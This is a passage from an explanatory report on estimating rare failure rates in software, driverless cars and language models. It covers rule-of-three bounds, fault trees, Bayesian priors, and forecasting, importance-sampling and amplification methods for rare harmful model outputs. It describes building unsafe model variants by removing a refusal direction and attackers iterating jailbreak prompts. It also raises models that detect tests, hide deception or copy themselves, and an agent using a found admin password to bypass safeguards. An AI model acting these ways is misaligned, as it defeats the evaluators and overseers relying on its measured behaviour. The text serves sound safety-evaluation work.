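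The bugs that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years, and fixing any one of them would barely change that rate.

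Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would need about 1.3 years to test a program that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't cover them. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the program.

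Neither paper denies that extremely reliable software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable before they had been in use for a long time.

Regulators have dealt with the problem in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. The aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software errors and called for good engineering practice instead. IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels used in factories, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level. *Software Reliability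 and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the same standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

The British limit seems the most honest of these approaches because it requires designers to add a second safeguard instead of claiming a failure rate several orders of magnitude lower for the first.

### How far does a driverless car have to drive?

Cars raise the same question with better data, because governments already count how often human drivers crash. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to match or beat figures like this one:

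| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, with a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The top row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The bottom row is for a company that wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive those 11 billion miles.

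A larger improvement takes less driving to detect. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below the human rate, a fleet that drove 580 million miles would have about an 87% chance of having two or fewer deaths, which would be few enough to show that it beats human drivers. But 580 million miles is still far more than a company could drive before it starts selling rides, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars' safety by test-driving alone.

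Since then, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven that sort of distance. Its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. This implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, Waymo calculates a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58.

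These are the company's own calculations, but earlier comparisons also found lower crash rates. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. They later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo reports 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

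Insurance claims are a useful check because the people who file them have no interest in making autonomous cars look safe. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

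There is much less evidence about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, human drivers would have three or four deaths in 270 million miles. Even if driverless cars had none over that distance, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the same as the human rate. One death would raise the bound to about 1.75. The right comparison is also uncertain, because the national average includes country roads, where city taxis rarely drive.

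The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, because many collisions that can seriously injure people can also kill them. It is weaker evidence about faults that don't occur in a milder form. A bad software update that sent hundreds of cars through red lights on the same morning might kill more people in an hour than the fleet had injured in a year, and no one could have predicted it from the injury record.

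### Building the probability from parts

Even if an accident has never happened, an analyst may be able to measure how often each failure that would lead to it occurs. An *event tree* starts with an initial problem, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to find the chance of the outcome at its end.

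An analyst builds a *fault tree* by working backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose a pump stops if its motor breaks or its power fails. The analyst adds the two probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. If cooling fails only when two pumps both stop, she multiplies their probabilities of stopping, provided the pumps fail independently. Analysts often use fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard in an event tree is to fail.

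The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made these methods famous. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied them to two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. No country had run reactors long enough to check such a figure by counting accidents.

In 1978, a committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee supported the use of event and fault trees, but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. It couldn't tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also criticised how the study handled failures that share a cause. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

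The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important sources of danger, and both contributed to the accident. Its trees were therefore a better guide to what might go wrong than to how often it would. Analysts can check parts of a tree against experience by using precursors, the near-accidents that the commission later began to score.

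### Two safeguards with one weakness

Shared causes can change the result of even a small tree. Suppose an AI coding agent tries to delete a live database once in 10,000 tasks. A confirmation step should block the command, and a backup should restore the data if that step fails. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 1,000.

If the two safeguards fail independently, they both fail 1 time in a million:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 billion

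Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause. The agent might find an administrator's password that lets it skip the confirmation step and delete the backup too. That alone makes both safeguards fail 1 time in 10,000, so the chance of a permanent loss is now about:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

| How the safeguards fail | Chance of permanent loss per task | Expected losses in a billion tasks |
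|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 |
| A tenth of failures have a shared cause | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| All failures have a shared cause | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

A shared weakness that causes only a tenth of the failures makes a permanent loss 100 times as likely. Engineers call a failure of several safeguards from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. If the company made each safeguard ten times as reliable but the share of common-cause failures stayed the same, the loss would become about ten times rarer. The same improvement would make it a hundred times rarer if the safeguards failed independently. The company would do better to keep the backup somewhere that password doesn't work.

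Testing the safeguards separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The company could run each one thousands of times, measure its failure rate accurately and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about how often both fail together. To rule out joint failures more frequent than 1 in 10,000, it would need to test both safeguards together about 30,000 times without seeing one.

Butler and Finelli make this point about aircraft that run three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour, given the same measurements.

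To test whether separate teams of programmers make different mistakes, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs developed separately can still fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000, but all the failures fall among the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails 1 time in 10. Both then fail on 1 input in 10,000, rather than the 1 in a million expected if failures were spread evenly across all inputs. A company that uses one AI model to check another's work could have the same problem, particularly if the two were trained on similar data.

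Touzet and colleagues show how analysts could adapt both kinds of tree to AI, and they say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. This omission is serious because a developer that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards, as if they were independent, can quickly reach a reassuringly low estimate of risk.

Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. A former ExxonMobil engineer gives the example of a flat spare tyre in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Suppose a backup system breaks about once in ten years and an engineer checks it every January. Each time it breaks, it will stay broken for six months on average before a check finds the fault, so there is about a 5% chance that it won't work when somebody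 needs it. Monthly checks would reduce this to about 0.4%.

### What a prior adds

The rule of three uses only the results of the trials. Engineers usually know more than that, such as how similar systems have performed, and Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge too. They start with a *prior*, which describes how likely they think each possible failure rate is before the trials begin, and then update it with the results.

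In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, the prior works like an imaginary record of a failures in b trials. After n real trials with x failures, the average estimate of the failure rate is:

(a + x) / (b + n)

With no failures, this is a / (b + n). Three analysts with different priors might reach these estimates:

| Imaginary record | Before the trials | After 10,000 clean trials | After 3 million clean trials |
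|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 0.1 failures in 100 trials | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| 1 failure in 10 million trials | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 13 million |

The third analyst learns almost nothing from 10,000 trials, because her prior is already equivalent to 10 million trials. The first two start with the same average estimate, but their final estimates differ by a factor of ten. More trials without a failure won't close that gap, because the parameter a comes entirely from the prior and only a real failure can increase it.

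An analyst who knows nothing about the failure rate must still choose a starting assumption. The usual way to express ignorance is to set a and b close to zero, but then the estimated failure rate is also close to zero after a single trial without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini instead try treating every failure rate as equally plausible before testing, which gives an upper bound of 3/n, the same as the rule of three.

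Under their prior, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, it would first need to run for a billion hours without failing.

A more confident prior can reduce the amount of testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In another example, engineers test a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and want to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. With one prior that leads to this conclusion, they would have to believe the chance was already 46% before testing. With another, they would have to believe it was 49.9%. In both cases, the test raises their estimate by four percentage points at most.

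A good track record provides less of such confidence than one might expect. If a company has used the same method on n projects and all of them met their safety target, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. This estimate also depends on someone being able to tell whether the first ten projects really met the target.

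Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) write that engineers can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a shut-off fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. If she has no idea how often it would fail if she were wrong, she has to allow for a 1% chance that it never works. The overall chance of failure on a given demand could then be about 1%, and nearly all of it would come from her doubt.

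A Bayesian estimate is still useful because it requires the analyst to write down her assumptions. Anyone who reads "1 in 30 million" should ask which prior the analyst used and what the estimate would be under a less optimistic one.

### Where the assumptions fail

Trials often differ from real use. Suppose an AI agent completes three million test tasks without wiping a database, but only 300 of them gave it the administrator access it would need to wipe one. For tasks with that access, the bound is 1 in 100, not 1 in a million. If customers give the agent that access every day, the tests without it are irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Similarly, Waymo's 92 million miles in Phoenix are little help in predicting how its cars would cope with snow.

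Training can make this worse for AI systems. MIRI's engineer warns that if developers train a model to pass their tests for deception, the model may learn to hide its deception instead of stopping. The model would then pass the tests whether or not it was still deceptive.

The trials may also depend on one another. A developer could reach three million trials by running the same 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, the developer has closer to 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is about 3 in 1,000. Methods such as importance sampling, which generates rare cases more often, can get more information from the same number of runs, but they need their own assumptions.

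Frequent updates limit the evidence available about any one version of a system. If a service runs 2,000 tasks a day and gets a new model every 30 days, each version completes only 60,000 tasks, enough to put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 20,000 if none of them fails. Combining the tasks from all versions gives a tighter bound, but assumes that no update made the system more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that some large programs reach a stage where a fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

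All these calculations also treat failure as a matter of chance, but some people cause failures on purpose. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets a model to give dangerous instructions. Three million random prompts have only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. An attacker, though, can start with a prompt that nearly works and try thousands of slight variations. Once he finds one that works and posts it online, the failure rate depends on how many people want to use it.

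## Can rare failures of language models be forecast?

The rule of three counts each trial as a pass or a fail, but a language model's probabilities can give evaluators more information. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator who can see those probabilities can work out how likely a harmful reply was, even if the model refused. Several research groups have used these probabilities to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting.

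*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about 100.

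Replies to the same prompt can also vary, because models usually choose their tokens partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it chose tokens partly at random and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Llama also looked safer than another model, Qwen2.5-7B, until the researchers had collected about 1,000 answers per question, after which it looked more dangerous.

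A failure can be rare because few prompts can cause it, or because the prompts that can cause it seldom do. A developer who sees no failures in a test can't tell which explanation applies or how rare the failure is.

### Extrapolating from the worst test scores

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first assign each prompt an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to estimate how much higher the highest ones would be in a larger test.

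The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a 1,000-year flood from a much shorter record. Its main theorem covers the maximum of many independent draws. If the suitably rescaled maximum approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families.

Jones and colleagues assume that the right family is the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with the way language models improve predictably with more training. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

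ψ = −log(−log p)

Under the Gumbel assumption, the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

Two points are enough to show how this works. Suppose 1 in 100 test prompts has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. A straight line in ψ means that it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

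| Share of prompts at least this risky | Chance of a harmful reply | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |
| 1 in a billion | 45% | Forecast |

In this case, a developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful replies, but could still forecast that the worst of a billion prompts would get a harmful reply almost half the time.

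To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They tested two Claude models, each with and without safety training. For each prompt, they calculated the probability of a specific sentence containing the answer, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

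The forecasts, made by fitting a line to the ten highest scores, were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, so a developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly wrong.

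Increasing the number of test prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on how many prompts the forecast covered. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release a dangerous model.

The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a fixed level of risk, such as a 50% chance of revealing a key word. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, while forecasts based on a bell curve were off by a factor of thousands.

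A model could give the same harmful instructions in many different words, so one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for all harmful replies. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, generating at least 100 replies to each prompt and searching them for a key word. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, but were correct about whether that probability would pass 50% in three-quarters of cases.

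They also tried the method on prompts that nobody had designed to cause harm. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases where a forecast is most useful, which are those where no test prompt has yet made the bad answer the more likely one. That was not much better than the bell curve's forecasts, which were off by 18 points.

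### Where the line bends

The largest samples in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, because Jones and colleagues needed to check their forecasts. They think the method would extend to billions of prompts, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line to a sample a million times the size of the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out three reasons why such a forecast can be wrong. One is that the ten highest scores vary by chance from one test to another, and the usual way of fitting the line makes the forecast slightly too high on average. That fits the finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low.

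The true line may also be curved. The highest scores in use will be above the straight line if the tail is heavier than the method assumes, and below it if the tail is lighter.

The most dangerous error occurs when a kind of prompt is missing from the test. Suppose 0.32% of prompts are deliberate attacks and the rest are ordinary attempts to misuse the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, in which case the line will reflect only the ordinary attempts. A sample of 891 prompts will usually contain at least one attack, and its score may be far above what the line predicts.

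Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and they underestimated the risk for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

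### Making failures common, then reweighting them

Another approach is to make the failure happen more often and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. An evaluator draws replies from an unsafe version of the model and gives each harmful one a weight:

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

The total weight of the harmful replies, divided by the number of all replies drawn, estimates how often the real model fails.

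Suppose a model can answer a question with a refusal or with one of two harmful replies, A and B. The evaluator draws 1,000 replies from the unsafe version and gets about the expected number of each:

| Reply | Real model | Unsafe version | Number drawn | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 500 | Not needed |
| A | 0.009% | 30% | 300 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.001% | 20% | 200 | 0.00005 |

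(300 × 0.0003 + 200 × 0.00005) / 1,000 = 0.0001

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is correct. If the evaluator had instead drawn 1,000 replies from the real model, there would have been a 90% chance that none were harmful.

The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the real model. Suppose the real model's only failures are reply A, which it gives 0.001% of the time, and reply B, which it gives 0.009% of the time. The unsafe version gives A half the time and B only once in 10,000 replies. In 1,000 draws from the unsafe version, the evaluator will probably get about 500 copies of A and no B, and estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. If one B turns up, its weight is 0.9, and the estimate jumps to about 9 in 10,000, which is nine times too high. The estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions,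 but an evaluator usually makes only one.

Evaluators can reweight prompts in the same way. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts in real use and half of those in the test, each failure on it gets a weight of 1/50,000. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used importance sampling on prompts to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model produce a particular token, when the model always picks the most likely token. They compared this method with extrapolation from the model's scores for each token.

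Angell and colleagues keep the question fixed and reweight the replies. To build an unsafe version of a model, they run it on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and average its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce a reply, over each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. They partly remove that direction as the model writes, so it refuses less often.

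Removing too much makes the model's replies very different from the original's and the weights erratic. So the researchers either blend the two models' predictions or have the unsafe version start a reply and the original finish it. They use a tenth of the questions to choose the best settings.

With 1,000 reweighted replies per question, most of the researchers' estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and for made-up facts, though they tested only 20 prompts for each.

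Many of the lowest estimates are impossible to check by counting failures. If a model fails 10 times in 10,000 replies, the 95% range for its failure rate already runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. For one question, the researchers estimate that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply about 5 times in a trillion. Confirming that by counting would take hundreds of billions of replies.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewrite with the same meaning. An estimate that is accurate for one wording can therefore be very wrong for the next user who asks the same thing in different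 words.

To allow for this, the researchers estimate the risk of many questions and use the results to forecast the worst of n new ones:

P(at least one is riskier than τ) = 1 − (share of questions no riskier than τ)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 test questions has more than a 10% chance of a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions will also exceed 10%. These forecasts were reliable when the researchers used 30% of the rewrites to predict the other 70%, but this was a fairly easy test because random splitting puts rewrites of nearly every question in both groups. If no test question has a risk above the threshold τ, the formula forecasts zero chance that any new question will, however many are asked. The evaluator would then still need something like the straight line that Jones and colleagues use.

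### Amplify, locate, estimate

Developers often *fine-tune* a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to make a particular failure rarer. If this works well, the failure may become too rare to measure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz use the fine-tuning itself to solve this problem.

Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned to compare passwords safely. A program that uses an ordinary equality test can take slightly longer when more of a guess is correct, which helps an attacker work out the password. In 2,000 attempts, both the original and the fine-tuned model typically make no such mistake, so a developer can't tell whether the fine-tuning helped. The researchers had to count failures over a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it did.

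The first step of their method is to *amplify* the failure by reversing the fine-tuning and continuing past the original model. For each possible next token:

log p_α = log p_original + α × (log p_original − log p_fine-tuned) − constant

The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the original is at α = 0. As α increases, whatever the fine-tuning suppressed becomes more common.

Suppose a failure depends on one token, which the fine-tuned model chooses once in 10,000 times and the original once in 1,000. The amplified model chooses it about once in 100 times at α = 1. An evaluator could measure that rate with relatively few samples, then divide by ten each time α is reduced by 1. For a single token, this is nearly exact while the failure stays rare. But a whole program contains many tokens, and its failure rate may not change by the same factor at each step.

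The second step is to *locate* a value of α high enough to produce failures to study, but not so high that nearly every reply fails and the failure rate levels off. The researchers generate 128 replies at each of a range of values and calculate how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. This distance shows roughly where the failure rate is still rising steadily, without anyone having to judge the replies.

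The last step is to *estimate* the rate and its slope from 1,024 replies at the chosen value. In the password example, 124 of them failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. The researchers find the slope by calculating how quickly the probability of each failed reply changes with α and taking the average. Then they work back to the model they care about:

estimated rate = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance)

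The distance from α = 4.5 to the fine-tuned model is 5.5. A slope of 1.5 would give an estimate of about 3 in 100,000, and a slope of 1.6 would nearly halve it. Over a long distance, a small error in the slope changes the estimate substantially.

Reichherzer and colleagues tried this on 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. They also reweighted the same replies with importance sampling. Both methods did well on short expressions like the password test, which fail in only one way. A separate version of importance sampling, which chose α by Angell and colleagues' criterion, was the most accurate on these tests.

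The two methods gave different estimates on longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways. The table gives each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 means the two match. "Coverage" is the share of real failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Measured rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
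| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

When the amplified model didn't produce the real failures, reweighting gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low, for the same reason as in the example with replies A and B. Extrapolation usually did better in these cases, but one of its estimates was eight times too low. An evaluator can't know how well the amplified model covers the real failures without first collecting them, which the method is supposed to avoid.

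In the second row, the fine-tuning had removed the original vulnerability from the failures the researchers counted. The remaining failures were code that used the safe function but mishandled an error when given a malicious file, which the benchmark's test still marked as insecure. Amplifying the original vulnerability measures these failures only indirectly.

On the short expressions, ALE needed judgements on 14,300 replies, compared with 56,100 for the separate version of importance sampling, but it generated 50,200 replies in total, only about a tenth fewer than importance sampling. A developer who pays experts to judge replies would therefore save a lot by using ALE, while one who checks them with a simple program would save little. When failures are very rare, both methods need far fewer replies than counting does.

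All the tests used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and the researchers scored the method only on failures that they counted at least five times. The method also needs the token probabilities of both models, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a chat window.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to fit the straight-line forecast rather than changing the forecast. If a model's ordinary failures carry no information about its rare ones, a better formula won't help, but training might make the two kinds of failure more alike.

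They take a large set of prompts and repeatedly split it at random into a small test and a large pretend deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the deployment from the test, and train the model to reduce the squared error:

loss = Σ wⱼ × (forecast scoreⱼ − actual scoreⱼ)²

Here j runs over the highest scores in the deployment, and the weights w make each tenfold increase in size count equally.

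A model can reduce this error in an undesirable way, by failing more on ordinary prompts until it fails about as often on them as on the rare ones. When the researchers trained a model without a safeguard and with a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. They now normally block any part of an update that would push a score up. This doesn't guarantee that every score falls, because one change to a model affects many prompts, so they still measure the risk afterwards.

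In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of roughly eight. Correcting the forecasts afterwards, or training the model only to leak less, cut the squared error by less than a factor of six.

The result is less useful than it sounds, because training also reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and ordinary safety training reduced it by about as much. When a leak is that unlikely, a tenfold error in the forecast matters little to a developer.

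A gentler version of the training, which changes the model as little as possible, is a better test of whether forecasts can improve while failures remain a concern. On the toxic WildChat prompts, this version cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 (about 1.8 for the error itself) and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training requires the developer to score a deployment-sized set of prompts, so the method saves effort only if she will later need many forecasts from small tests. Training can also damage the model. In the first attempts on WildChat, both this method and ordinary safety training ruined the model's replies because the penalty meant to preserve them applied at the wrong point in the reply.

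A model might also improve its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. This is reassuring about delayed leaks, but they trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the largest models in use.

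### What each method assumes

| Method | Prompts | Measure of failure | Shape of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | The test and real use have the same mix | A probability for each prompt | Straight on the chosen scale |
| Reweighting prompts | The evaluator knows how common each kind is | A yes-or-no result, such as one particular token | No set shape, but the sample must include the prompts that matter |
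| Reweighting replies | One prompt at a time, or a representative sample | A yes-or-no judgement and the token probabilities | No set shape, but the unsafe version must fail in the same ways |
| Amplify, locate, estimate | Fixed prompts or a representative sample | A yes-or-no judgement and both models' token probabilities | The log of the failure rate changes steadily with amplification |
| Training for predictability | Training prompts resemble later ones | A score that training can change | Training makes it fit the forecast better |

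Developers can combine some of these methods. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to get the elicitation probabilities their forecasts need with less computation, and Angell and colleagues' method can supply those probabilities. The combination would cover rare prompts as well as rare replies, but it would still depend on a straight tail, a representative set of prompts, and a judge, usually another language model, that identifies harm correctly.

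The choice of method also depends on how dangerous the failure is. Importance sampling and amplification make a model fail often. That is harmless when the failure is an insecure line of code, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. The straight-line forecast doesn't require any failures.

### Failures outside the test

Each of these methods starts with a particular behaviour, such as leaking a password, so none can forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure. A perfect forecast of how often a coding agent writes insecure code would not help predict whether it will delete a live database. The methods can forecast even a measured behaviour only if the test contains the kind of prompt that causes it or an unsafe version of the model produces it.

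The forecasts also stop being valid when the users change. If many people copy an attack that someone has posted online, the failure rate rises even though the model is the same. Checking that the old and new prompts look similar isn't enough, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. They trained a model to forecast well under one such change, but they needed samples from the new population, which a developer usually doesn't have before release.

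Forecasting is harder when a model behaves differently after detecting a test. Suppose a model detects 99% of test prompts and never fails on those, but fails on one in 1,000 of all other prompts, including those in real use. In a test of a million prompts, it would fail about 10 times. The evaluator would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low. Testing a billion prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

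More sophisticated estimates don't fix this. The straight line would extend scores that are already too low. Importance sampling may get an unsafe version of the model to misbehave during a test, but the weights then convert the result into an estimate of the real model's behaviour on the same test prompt, which could be exactly right and still not hold outside the test. Training on test prompts could make the problem worse if the model learns to be predictable only when it detects one.

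A model may behave differently in use even if it isn't detecting tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe a question that tells a model it has found an email about its replacement and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would come across that email among lunch plans, company policies and project files. Nobody would ask it the question, and it might have the tools to make the copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence on how much such answers differ from an agent's behaviour is preliminary. But their doubt about questionnaires applies directly to the multiple-choice questions that Jones and colleagues used to forecast power-seeking and self-copying.

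Jones and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to keep calculating elicitation probabilities after release, on the prompts that people actually send. A developer could then see the highest probabilities rising and act before a failure occurs. Real prompts would also reflect changes in the users and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The developer would still have to know which failure to look for, and the warning might come too late if a new kind of prompt causes the failure the first time someone tries it.

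## Do evaluations of AI systems report how bad failures are?

Many widely used tests of AI agents don't record how bad failures are, and without that information a forecast of how often a model fails is much less useful. GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, compares an agent's final answer with the correct one. τ-bench, which simulates a customer service desk, checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. An agent that fails to issue a refund and an agent that refunds $5,000 too much both get zero for the task.

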